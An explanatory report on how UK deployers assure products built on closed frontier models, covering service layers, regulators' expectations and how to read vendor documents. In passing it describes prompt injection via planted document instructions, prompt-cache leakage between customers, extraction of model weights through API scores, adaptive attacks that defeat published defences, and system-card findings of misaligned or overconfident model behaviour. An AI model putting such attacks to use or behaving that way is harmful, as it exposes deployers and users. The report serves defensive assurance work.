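# Assuring applications built on frontier models that deployers cannot inspect

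## Who controls what when a product runs on a closed model

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program trained on a very broad body of text and other data so that people can use it for many tasks, such as answering questions, summarising files, writing software and operating other programs. Researchers also call this a foundation model, a term that *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines in much the same way. Frontier models are the most capable of these models at any given time. Few organisations have the hardware, data and engineering skill to train one, so most rent access. The vendor is the company that supplies the model. The deployer is the organisation that builds or runs a product on the model and answers for that product to users and regulators.

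Many of the strongest models are closed. Their weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, stay on servers that customers cannot log in to. Customers send inputs and receive outputs.

Application-level assurance means gathering and presenting evidence that a product is fit for a stated use. The product is the whole application: the model, the instructions and documents given to it, the filters around it, the user interface and the staff. With a closed model, the deployer can see only part of what it has to assure, and how much it sees depends on how the application works and how the deployer bought access.

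### What goes out and what comes back

Deployers reach a closed model through an API (application programming interface), a connection through which one program makes requests of another. Suppose a housing association runs an assistant for tenants who need repairs. A tenant types that the boiler has lost pressure and asks when someone will come. The association's software does not simply pass the question on. It assembles a longer text, the prompt, which contains:

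- standing instructions, or the system prompt, for example to discuss repairs only and never to promise a date that is not in the diary;
- the tenant's question and the conversation so far;
- passages that a search has just pulled from the association's repairs policy;
- descriptions of tools, meaning other software (here the appointment diary) that the model can ask the application to use.

The software sends all this to the vendor with the name of the model to use and a few settings, such as a limit on length. The vendor returns text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If that text is a request to consult the diary, the association's software looks up the appointment, adds the result to the prompt and makes another call. Before the tenant sees anything, a guardrail (a check outside the main model call) might hold back any answer containing a date that is not in the diary.

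Vendors charge by the token, and the bill is hard to check because many models produce intermediate reasoning that the deployer pays for but never receives. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on models sold as a service, cites work showing that these hidden tokens often outnumber the tokens of the answer by more than ten to one. At ten to one, a deployer who receives a 300-token answer is billed for 3,300 tokens and can count only 300 of them.

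The model also receives the association's instructions, the tenant's words and text from retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, and no mechanism inside current models enforces a ranking among them. An attacker can therefore plant a sentence in a document that works as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. As a result, a deployer has less control over its own prompt than it might suppose.

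### Five layers, and who can see into them

Zhou and colleagues divide a model service into five layers.

*Model supply* covers the training data, the base model, the further training that shapes how it behaves and what it refuses, and any fine-tuning (extra training on a customer's own examples). The developer controls this layer. A deployer sees the model's name, usually a version, and whatever documents the developer publishes. Some vendors accept fine-tuning examples through the API, so a customer can change the model without being able to inspect it. Researchers have found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the customer means no harm.

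The *inference runtime* is the system that runs the trained model on each request. To save money, it processes many customers' requests together and stores pieces of earlier work for reuse. Whoever operates the servers controls it. The deployer sees little except how long a reply takes, but that timing can reveal stored prompts. In an audit the survey describes, Gu and colleagues examined 17 commercial API providers in the second half of 2024, detected stored prompts at eight, and found that seven of those eight shared the store between users. This sharing can let one customer confirm guesses about another's prompt.

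*Interface and metering* is the gateway that checks the customer's credentials, applies limits and content rules, returns the output and counts tokens for the bill. Customers can observe what they received and what they paid for only at this point, and the vendor decides how much to show them. Some APIs used to return detailed scores for how likely each possible next token was. Carlini and colleagues used such scores to reconstruct one layer of OpenAI's production models for less than $20, after which providers restricted the feature. This protected the vendors' property but also left ordinary customers with less information for testing.

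*Context assembly* is the deployer's own software for building the prompt and running the tools, and the deployer can log all of it. *Output and downstream use* covers the answers on the screen, the actions that tools carry out, and any text that is passed on. The deployer chooses what to release and which actions need a person's approval, but the association can't control an answer once a tenant has pasted it into an email.

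| Layer | Who controls it | What the deployer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model supply | Developer | Model name, version, published documents |
| Inference runtime | Vendor or cloud platform | Response times and outages |
| Interface and metering | Vendor or cloud platform | Outputs, errors, reported token counts, bills |
| Context assembly | Deployer, with content from users and outside sources | Everything the application sends |
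| Output and downstream use | Deployer, until text or an action leaves the application | Everything that comes back, and what its own tools do |

Black-box access covers only a system's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also covers the model's weights and internal computations. A deployer of a closed model has black-box access to model supply, the runtime and the interface, and can inspect the inside of only the layers it runs itself. An investigator with white-box access can examine the computation behind an answer, or train the model further to find out what it can do, but a black-box tester learns only how the system responded to the inputs that were tried.

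### Direct, through a cloud platform, or inside a finished product

The table applies when the deployer writes its own application. In that case, direct API access involves two parties, the deployer and the model developer, with one contract between them.

Many organisations instead reach the same models through a cloud platform that already hosts their data. The developer still controls model supply, but the platform runs the gateway and bills the customer. Depending on the offering, the platform may also run the servers or pass the calls on. The deployer has to find out which company does what, because a safeguard that the developer describes for its own service may not operate on the platform's. Zhou and colleagues add that when a reseller or gateway claims to serve a particular developer's model, the customer cannot verify the claim without some extra mechanism. This should worry customers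 of an obscure discount reseller more than customers of a large cloud company under contract to the developer, though neither group can see the model running.

An organisation that buys a finished product, such as a helpdesk or legal research tool with a model inside, can inspect much less than one that builds on a model itself. The supplier has written the instructions, chosen the documents and set the guardrails. The buyer sees some settings and the output, but not how the context is assembled. It may not know which model it is using, and the supplier may be able to rewrite the instructions or switch models without asking. If the buyer offers the product to its own users, it is still the deployer. Advice for people who build on models can suit such a deployer poorly. Williams and colleagues, for instance, define downstream developers as those who modify a model or build software around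 it, which excludes those who use one as it comes.

In a private deployment, the model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits, an arrangement common in finance, healthcare and government. This can let the customer inspect the runtime, but it does not reveal how the developer trained the model.

### Three questions that need different evidence

The question "Is it safe to use this?" is too broad to assure anything against because it combines at least three questions about different layers.

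The housing association can test from outside whether the application does its job, without knowing why the model answers as it does. Using its own documents and its tenants' questions, it can check that the application answers repair questions correctly, doesn't invent appointments, and quickly hands over to a person when a tenant reports a smell of gas.

The runtime and the gateway raise the question of whether the vendor is supplying what it promised. This includes whether the model that answers is the one in the contract, whether it has changed since the tests, and whether the vendor handles data as agreed and charges correctly. The deployer can rely on the contract and monitor the model's outputs.

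*Is the model itself safe?* A model that answers questions about boiler repair may also be able to help someone break into a computer network, or may behave in ways its developer did not intend and that never show up when people ask about repairs. These hazards exist whatever product is built on the model. The evidence about them comes mostly from the developer and from outside evaluators it has given access to.

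One of these can have a good answer while another has a bad one. If the vendor quietly replaced the model with a cheaper one, the assistant might still pass every repairs test, because the test questions were easy for both models. No single party holds all the evidence, either. Williams and colleagues point out that downstream developers may lack the access or information to identify the risks of their own modifications, while upstream developers cannot foresee everything others will do with a model.

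### What customers can do without the vendor

In a November 2026 survey, Zhou and colleagues at Peking University recorded, for each defence they reviewed, whether a customer could deploy it without the provider's cooperation. Their database searches, which ran to June 2026, returned 2,316 records. After removing duplicates, screening and following up citations, they had 120 studies: 52 of attacks, 18 of measurements or benchmarks, and 50 of defences.

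Customers can deploy 20 of the 50 alone. The other 30 need the provider.

The 20 methods all work on top of an unmodified API. Seven add checks or markings around the model call, such as filters for harmful requests. Five disguise sensitive words before the prompt leaves the deployer's systems. Four are designs that restrict what the application can do with untrusted text. Two protect private examples in the prompt, one tunes a model for a single task so that it has no general tendency to follow instructions, and one tests statistically whether the API is serving the right model. The other 30 methods include changes to the model's training and every cryptographic or hardware mechanism, including proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. A deployer can therefore get the strongest guarantees against a careless or dishonest provider only if that provider agrees to supply them.

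The count covers published methods and does not measure how much protection they give. Researchers had tried only 15 of the 50 defences on a production service. Of the 20 that aim to keep a model's behaviour within policy, only five had been fully tested against an attacker who knew the defence and adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues ran attacks of that kind against twelve published defences and got past all of them, with success rates above 90% against most. The 20/30 split on deployability also rests on judgement. When a second author independently coded 30 of the studies, agreement on deployability was good, but it was one of the two points on which the coders agreed least. The survey excludes factual errors that occur without an attacker, so it does not address whether the housing association's assistant gets the repairs policy right.

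Service integrity means that the vendor supplies what it promised, which requires two conditions. For every request in the customer's workload, the spread of possible outputs must match that of the contracted model, within an agreed tolerance for harmless technical variation. The charge must also equal the published price for the tokens the service used. A customer who sees only individual answers cannot detect a breach of either condition, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Customers can run only one defence against such breaches by themselves. With a closed model, that defence can only compare the API's outputs with its own past outputs, and it cannot check the bill.

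Zhou and colleagues reviewed seven groups of standards clause by clause: the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications, the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks, guides from the Cloud Security Alliance, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act, and China's rules for generative AI. Several address malicious files in the supply chain, but none requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it consumed. A certificate of conformity with one of these standards is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a deployer is getting the model it pays for.

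### How many UK organisations are in this position

There is no official count of the UK organisations that depend on closed general-purpose models, but two government and regulatory surveys from October 2026 indicate the scale. For its *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade commissioned 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses between January and April. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that the share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. The 32% covers all AI, so it is an upper limit on the share of businesses that depend on closed models.

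The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 86% of the 196 responding firms were using AI. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Third parties supplied 39% of all systems, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among the systems that firms rated as highly material, the third-party share was 53%, up from 35% two years earlier. Highly material systems were about 7% of all those reported, so the ones supplied by third parties made up a little under 4% of the total. The regulators warned that the respondents and scope had changed between surveys, which makes the trend less certain than the 2026 levels.

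In the same survey, 77% of firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, and 24% claimed it of third-party systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. Applying their usual model-risk rules to vendors' models was a governance difficulty for 54% of firms. Regulated firms remain responsible for their own due diligence on those vendors.

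## What UK regulators expect of an organisation that uses someone else's model

UK regulators have no shared rulebook for products built on closed models. Each applies its sector's existing duties, which fall mainly on the organisation that serves the public. Social landlords in England, for instance, must make an emergency hazard safe within 24 hours of learning about it. If a landlord's AI repairs assistant files a report of exposed wiring as a routine job, the landlord is still responsible for meeting that deadline, not the company that trained the model. A deployer therefore has to list its existing duties and work out what evidence would persuade its regulator that the new product still meets them. Banking supervisors have described that evidence in the most detail.

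### What a bank must show about a vendor's model

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, sets out its expectations on model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024. Model risk means the losses and bad decisions that result when a model is wrong or people use it for the wrong purpose. A supervisory statement is not legislation, but supervisors are likely to question a firm that ignores one.

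The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the policy statement that introduced SS1/23, limits it to UK banks, building societies and PRA-designated investment firms that have permission to use internal models to calculate regulatory capital, the financial cushion they must hold against losses. These are mostly the larger firms. The PRA had first proposed to include firms of every size, but it narrowed the scope because it had not yet settled which small firms would get simpler rules, and it promised to return to the rest. Insurers are also excluded. A small bank without an approved internal model must still manage the risks of its models as it would any other risk, but SS1/23 does not set out how it should do so.

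The PRA's definition of a model includes systems with qualitative output, such as the text a language model produces. Some banks questioned whether a rule about models should cover such systems. The definition is broader than the one in the American guidance of the time, and the PRA chose it to include recommendation systems and other machine learning whose output is not a number.

SS1/23 sets four expectations for models bought from a vendor. Suppose a bank uses a closed model to sort incoming complaints into urgent and routine.

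| Expectation | What the bank can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy itself that the vendor has validated the model to the bank's own standards | Read the vendor's published tests and ask for more | Results the vendor keeps to itself |
| Verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant | Check how the model handles UK products, UK complaint rules and the way its customers write | The training data |
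| Validate its own use of the model | Compare the model's sorting with past complaints that staff have already classified | Why the model sorted a complaint as it did |
| Monitor results on its own cases | Have staff re-read a sample every month | Certainty of hearing before the vendor changes the model |

The bank can do most of the checking of its own use of the model and its own results without outside help. The expectation about the vendor's validation is much harder to meet, because it depends on what the vendor is willing to disclose.

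During the consultation, banks pointed out that they could not always reproduce full documentation for a vendor's model. The PRA accepted that vendors' documents would be less detailed than a bank's own and that vendors had no obligation to disclose proprietary information. It still expects the bank to hold enough detail to validate its use of the model, even when the vendor withholds such information. If the documents are not detailed enough for the intended use, the bank can press the vendor for more, choose a less demanding use or decide not to use the model.

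Some models recalibrate themselves as new data arrive, and the PRA also expects firms to guard against small changes in these models that add up to a large one nobody has tested. This expectation is relevant to closed models too, because a vendor can produce the same result by adjusting a model a little at a time, and the bank may not know that the model has changed.

Under SS1/23, one or more senior managers, most likely including the chief risk officer, must also answer for the whole framework, even when they delegate the work. The board must keep model risk within limits it has agreed to and know enough to challenge its managers. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the senior managers regime, which makes named individuals personally answerable for parts of a financial firm, prescribes no responsibility for AI, so each firm has to decide who is responsible for it.

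### The argument over looking inside

When the PRA consulted on SS1/23, generative AI was not yet widespread in banks. Only 11 of the 26 respondents answered the question about AI, and they broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, one with challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one with the biggest international banks and one with insurers. Several participants still called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. But several also said that the traditional approach to validation could not last as generative and agentic systems spread. (An agentic system, or agent, carries out tasks in several steps and takes actions through other software.) The traditional approach concentrated on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. Participants said this was no longer tenable, or not fully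 effective, for complex AI, and that firms should focus more on testing and monitoring the whole system's outcomes and setting guardrails around them.

There is a good case for relying on outcome testing. A validator can read a conventional credit-scoring model and see how many points it adds for income or deducts for a missed payment, but nobody can read a frontier model's billions of weights that way, and the deployer does not have them. A supervisor who insisted on an explanation of how the model works would either rule out closed models or collect documents that only looked like explanations. Outcome testing also covers more of what can go wrong for a customer. A bad decision about a complaint may come from the instructions, a retrieved policy document or a hurried member of staff, and a test of the finished application can catch all of these. The bank can repeat the test after every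 update.

However, people who understand how a credit model works can predict where it will fail. If they see that it relies on rising house prices, they can warn the bank before prices fall, whereas a tester who looks only at outcomes discovers the weakness once borrowers default.

Outcome testing also requires the bank to find out the right answer soon. It may not learn that a complaint was wrongly marked routine until the customer goes to the ombudsman months later. Even when staff check promptly, they can miss a serious change. If they re-read 200 complaints marked routine each month and 1% are wrongly marked, they should expect to find two errors. If the error rate doubles, they should expect four, a difference that could easily be chance. The bank also cannot learn from its complaints how the model would respond to a quite different request.

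At least for bought-in models, SS1/23 is closer to the participants' view than it appears from the dispute. Three of its four vendor expectations concern relevance, use and results, which a bank can check without inspecting the model. The fourth, that the vendor's validation should match the bank's own standard, is harder to meet. If that standard still demands an explanation of the model's inner workings, no vendor of a frontier model can meet it, and the bank has to rewrite the standard before it can use the model.

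The roundtables are evidence of what some firms think, not of what works. Participants spoke on condition of anonymity, the summary gives their numbers only as "some", "several" or "most", and the firms calling for a change of method would have to carry it out themselves. They asked for more than relief, though, and some wanted supervisors to share the good and bad practice they had seen. In November the PRA published slides on how firms were applying SS1/23 to AI.

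The Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group of practitioners that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) convene, has reached a similar position. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members at the June meeting favoured outcome-based validation together with stronger oversight of suppliers. They proposed managing risk at the level of the whole AI system while also testing its parts separately, because a vendor can update one model without changing the others. They observed that firms often rate generative AI as high risk under SS1/23 almost regardless of what it is used for, and suggested letting firms take mitigating factors into account. One member asked whether complexity alone should determine the rating, since banks have long experience of complex models and, in that member's view, the new difficulty is that outputs are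 unpredictable.

Another suggestion from the same meeting was that developers and deployers should have separate playbooks for explaining their systems, because they face different problems. A deployer can explain why it chose a model, what the model is allowed to do, who checks it and how a customer can challenge the result, but it cannot explain the model itself.

### Updates at short notice

Monitoring outcomes works best if the deployer knows when to check more closely. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that members working on concentration risk described firms with limited visibility of a model's design, performance changes and update schedule. According to the minutes, vendors often made changes at short notice, and firms had little control over them. If many firms use the same model, one update can cause the same error at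 all of them on the same day.

Amazon Web Services and Microsoft have members on the consortium, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the membership list for either meeting, so these are largely customers' and cloud companies' accounts of what developers do. Still, these accounts fit the 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA. Wraight reports that 34% of firms in the survey named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, and 49% had difficulty overseeing systems that third parties supply or materially influence.

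Contracts could close part of this gap, but firms at the roundtables complained that negotiations were slow because AI suppliers varied in how well they knew regulated firms' compliance requirements. Some expected the market to produce minimum standards eventually, and several thought the Bank of England could bring financial and technology firms together to agree them sooner. Some also warned that changing supplier may become harder once a firm uses agents throughout its core processes, which would weaken the firm's bargaining position as it came to depend more on the supplier.

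The consortium's co-chairs said in June that a final publication later in 2026 would bring together the workshops' conclusions. The consortium's minutes are not regulatory guidance, and members speak for themselves, not for their institutions.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA regulates how financial firms treat their customers, and it has decided against AI-specific rules. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for exposing consumers to potentially serious harm through a "wait-and-see" approach (A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* (2026)). The committee wanted practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA spoke to about 140 firms during 2025 and reported in April 2026 that they found it a "challenge" to judge whether a supplier's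 use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks (MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026)), but it added no new expectations.

The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. It collects examples of good and poor practice from supervision, talks with industry and schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's help. It has three themes: the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, with particular attention to vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, the ability to keep important services running. The warning that matters most to users of closed models is against relying too heavily on AI providers, which O'Hanlon (2026) highlights in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

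A firm can rely too much on a provider by trusting its claims too readily or by being unable to operate without its service. More testing helps with the first problem, because a bank that has tried the model on its own customers' complaints has evidence besides the vendor's claims. Testing doesn't help a bank keep operating when the service fails. For that, the bank needs a second supplier or a manual process that staff still know how to run.

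On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the central point for deployers, that the business and its senior managers keep the firm's regulatory obligations when an agent does the work. An insurer whose agent cancels the wrong policy, for example, can't send the customer to the model's developer for redress. Firms must also communicate transparently with customers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*.

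Lawyers disagree about how much the October examples clarify. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence, because it expects closer supervision (LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, 2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the paper does little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). They can both be right, because the examples show what has gone well or badly elsewhere but give no threshold that would satisfy the FCA, such as an error rate or a minimum number of test cases, so each firm has to choose its own and defend it.

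### Oversight of the cloud providers

Since January 2025 the regulators have also had rules for companies whose failure could disturb the whole financial system. The rules apply to a company once the Treasury designates it a critical third party. The Treasury has designated four companies, all cloud providers, from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups respectively. It has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic. Wraight reports that oversight was due to begin on 13 July 2026.

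The choice reflects where the dependence lies. Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the 2026 survey, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage. The figure is rough because only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire.

A designated provider must tell the regulators and affected customers about serious incidents, and must give customer firms enough information to manage the risk of relying on its services. Most deployers can't demand that much. But the regime concerns resilience, meaning whether the service stays up, how it recovers and who is told about a failure. Designation is not a form of authorisation, and a bank that reaches a model through one of the four designated providers can't treat designation as evidence that the model gives sound answers.

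### Health: two safety cases and a supplier outside both

The NHS in England divides safety work between the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that deploys it. The manufacturer must follow the standard DCB0129, and the deploying organisation must follow DCB0160. Both must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and write a clinical safety case that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. NHS England has had both standards under review.

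The two standards do not fit closed models well. The manufacturer is the company that sells the finished product to the hospital, and neither standard requires a safety case from a developer that supplies only a general-purpose model. A hospital that builds its own tool on an API is both manufacturer and deployer, so it has to meet both standards.

AI scribes, for example, listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In its April 2025 guidance, NHS England expects an organisation that adopts one to obtain the supplier's DCB0129 evidence, complete its own DCB0160 assessment, assess the effect on patients' privacy and check whether the product needs registration as a medical device. In June 2025 NHS England wrote to warn that products that did not meet the requirements were in wide use, and that the organisations using them were taking on the risk.

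One hazard in the log might be that the scribe leaves out a drug allergy the patient mentioned. The safety officer can record the hazard, judge how badly a patient could be hurt and require the clinician to read the note before saving it, all without knowing why a model drops a detail. Estimating how often the scribe makes this omission is harder, because it takes trials with the product itself, and the estimate may not hold once the supplier moves to a new model.

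The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device if its intended purpose is medical. In 2023 it said that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to qualify if its developer made no medical claims for it, but that a product built on or adapted from the model for a medical purpose probably would. Device law therefore applies to the company that turns a general model into a diagnostic aid, but usually not to the company that trained the model. Since June 2025, device manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor products in use and report serious incidents. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026.

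Makers of medical software have for years dealt with components they can't inspect, which the international standard IEC 62304 calls software of unknown provenance. A manufacturer that uses one must specify what it has to do and assess its known faults. The same approach suits a closed model, except that a model behind an API, unlike an ordinary software component, may change without the organisation using it installing a new version.

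### Personal data along the supply chain

Data protection law applies to any deployer, in any sector, that sends personal data to a model. The UK GDPR, the main statute, places most duties on the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and fewer on the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

The housing association is the controller for its tenants' repair requests. If the vendor uses the text only to return answers, it is probably a processor. If it also keeps the text to train its next model, it is deciding on a purpose of its own and becomes a controller for that use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, looks at what each company decides rather than the label in the contract. In a 2024 consultation on responsibility along the generative AI supply chain, it suggested that developers and deployers might often be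 joint controllers, because a developer's choices shape so much of what happens to the data. The developer would then share the duties directly, but the deployer would still have its own.

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The assessment describes the processing, the risks and the measures against them. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables said this requirement slowed their projects, but it is useful for a closed model because it requires the deployer to find out where text sent to the model goes, who keeps it and for how long. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some restrictions on fully automated decisions, but it kept the assessment requirement and did not move responsibility from the deployer to the vendor.

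### Central government

Government departments work under policy more than statute. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for officials. These include keeping meaningful human control at the right stages, managing a system over its whole life, involving commercial staff from the start and having the right assurance in place. As guidance, it leaves each department to decide how much evidence is enough for a given use.

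Government policy makes the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for departments, and for public bodies that deliver services or deal directly with the public. They must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with people directly. The record covers what the tool does, who supplied it, which model and data it uses, how staff oversee it and what risks the team has found. A team using a closed model can describe the tool's purpose and oversight from its own knowledge, but for the training data it can only repeat what the vendor has published or write that it does not know.

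Such an admission has some value because it shows readers what the department does not know. But a published record does not mean the system has been approved, and a system can be poor even if its record is complete.

### What the law asks of the developer

No UK statute in force gives deployers a general right to safety information from the developer of the model they use. A bank must be able to validate its use of a model, and a hospital must write a safety case for its AI scribe, but no law requires the developer to give them its test results, tell them about newly discovered weaknesses or notify them before changing the model.

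Suppliers have some narrower duties. A processor must give the controller the information needed to show that the processor is meeting its data protection obligations, and must allow audits. These duties cover security and the handling of personal data, but not what the model can do. The critical third parties regime covers the resilience of four cloud companies. Contract law penalises false statements that induce a customer to sign, so a vendor that misdescribes its tests takes a legal risk. But English law imposes no general duty on a seller to volunteer information the customer has not asked for. The European Union goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build on them. The UK government has instead chosen a roadmap for growing a market in independent AI assurance, which does not bind developers.

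Reform in finance has so far not changed the deployer's position. The FCA launched the Mills Review in January 2026 to consider AI in retail financial services, and the review made seven recommendations. The senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty will stay unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, though the firm expects clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA also promised to review its perimeter, the boundary between activities that need its authorisation and those that do not. Moving that boundary could bring some AI services under direct regulation, but the promise to review it does not commit the FCA to moving it.

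In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. Parliament had not passed such a law by early December 2026. Lord Holmes of Richmond reintroduced a private member's bill in March 2025 that would have created an AI authority, but it did not become law either. For now, a UK deployer gets safety information from a model developer if the developer chooses to publish it, or if the deployer has the bargaining power to require it in the contract.

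## What the vendor's documents and contract tell a deployer

Most of a deployer's evidence about the model comes from documents that the vendor wrote with other readers in mind. Sales staff write launch pages, lawyers write terms of service, and safety teams write reports for governments and researchers as much as for customers. Much of this is usable evidence, but a deployer has to match each claim about its application to a document that can support it, and for some claims there is none.

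Which documents apply depends on the exact model and version, the company that serves it and how the deployer buys it. Dated copies are worth saving because developers edit these documents after publication, and a deployer that keeps only a link can lose the text it relied on. A system card, for example, is a developer's report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards at release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and by 11 June it had changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

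### What each document can support

For the housing association's repairs assistant, the usual papers are good for different things.

| Document | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System card | How the model did in the developer's tests at release | How it does with the association's instructions and policies |
| Safety framework | Which severe risks the developer has promised to test for | Whether the developer will keep or rewrite the promise |
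| Risk report | The developer's argument that severe risks are acceptable | Ordinary mistakes in a product |
| Usage policy | Whether the vendor allows the intended use, and on what conditions | Whether the model is any good at it |
| Security certificate or audit report | How the vendor protects the systems within a stated scope | The quality of the answers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That the vendor has an organised way of managing its AI work | Whether a particular model is safe |
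| Data-processing terms | What the vendor may do with tenants' messages, and for how long | Whether practice matches the terms |
| Service terms | What the vendor must do, what it may change and what it owes if it fails | Whether the service is good enough for repairs |

Safety frameworks and risk reports deal with catastrophes. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits the company to test its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings. The company can change these thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists new ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so anyone who cites the framework should include its date.

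That report makes eight claims about misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that pursues goals the developer and deployer did not intend. Much of the argument concerns Anthropic's own use of its models. One step covers use by outsiders, which the company considers less likely than internal use to lead to catastrophic harm. The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed an argument of this kind from Anthropic, which makes that argument better evidence than an unreviewed one, but neither the argument nor the review is evidence about whether the assistant will invent an appointment.

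An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system: its policies, division of responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews of all three. The auditor checks that the organisation has these things and follows them, but does not test a model. A vendor whose model gets half its answers wrong could still be certified if it had a working process for handling complaints. People easily misread the certificate because the standard has "artificial intelligence" in its title.

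The value of a certificate also depends on who issued it. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the national accreditation body UKAS was still piloting accreditation for companies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. A deployer should check whether the certificate carries an accreditation mark, which legal entity it names and which services it covers.

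A vendor's evidence of security is usually a certificate of compliance with ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, or a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm describes and tests the company's controls. A "Type 2" SOC 2 report is the most informative because it covers how the controls worked over several months and lists the failures the auditor found. Vendors normally release it only under a confidentiality agreement. The report can reassure the association about who has access to tenants' messages on the vendor's servers.

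The deployer needs to check the vendor's data terms against what it tells its own users. If the vendor may keep prompts for 30 days to look for abuse, the association can't promise tenants that their messages will be deleted when the chat ends.

### Reading one system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 to customers in September. The model's *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September, opens with a summary of Anthropic's findings. This is how seven of them look to the housing association.

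| Anthropic's finding | What it concerns | What the association can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely refuses harmless requests | The application | Try real tenants' questions, including ones about gas and bleach |
| Cyber filters have a temporarily wider safety margin, and Anthropic is still working to reduce false alarms | The application | Check that questions about door-entry codes and broadband get through |
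| The model matched or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every reported prompt injection test | The application | Plant instructions in test documents and see what happens |
| As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison | The model in general, and the application if it has powerful tools | Limit the tools and test those that remain |
| Anthropic treats it as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons | The model in general | Little, since repairs tests don't touch it |
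| Internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development work due to AI | The model in general | Nothing, because the data are internal |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | The model in general | Read the argument, but not check it |

Even where the association can run its own check, the card is mainly useful for deciding what to check. The prompt injection finding compares the model with another model, and Anthropic then warns about malicious instructions. A deployer whose product reads outside documents therefore needs to read the detailed results as well as the summary.

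Unfavourable findings deserve more weight than favourable ones, since a developer has little reason to exaggerate them. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports several that a deployer could turn into tests. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Output quality varied by language, which matters to an association whose tenants write in Polish or Bengali. The model also made up facts slightly more often than the earlier Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall.

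Those last two results are compatible, because a model that attempts more questions can produce both. Suppose an old model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and responds "I don't know" to 30. If a new one answers 72 correctly, gets 13 wrong and responds "I don't know" to 15, it is more accurate but also invents more answers. For a repairs assistant the inventions probably matter more, because a tenant given a false date will wait at home instead of ringing the office, as they would if given no date.

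A card also goes out of date when the model changes. Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5 after two months, and Opus 5.5's rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests was slightly lower, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. A deployer that moved to Opus 5.5 but still relied on the July card for Opus 5 would be using results for the wrong model.

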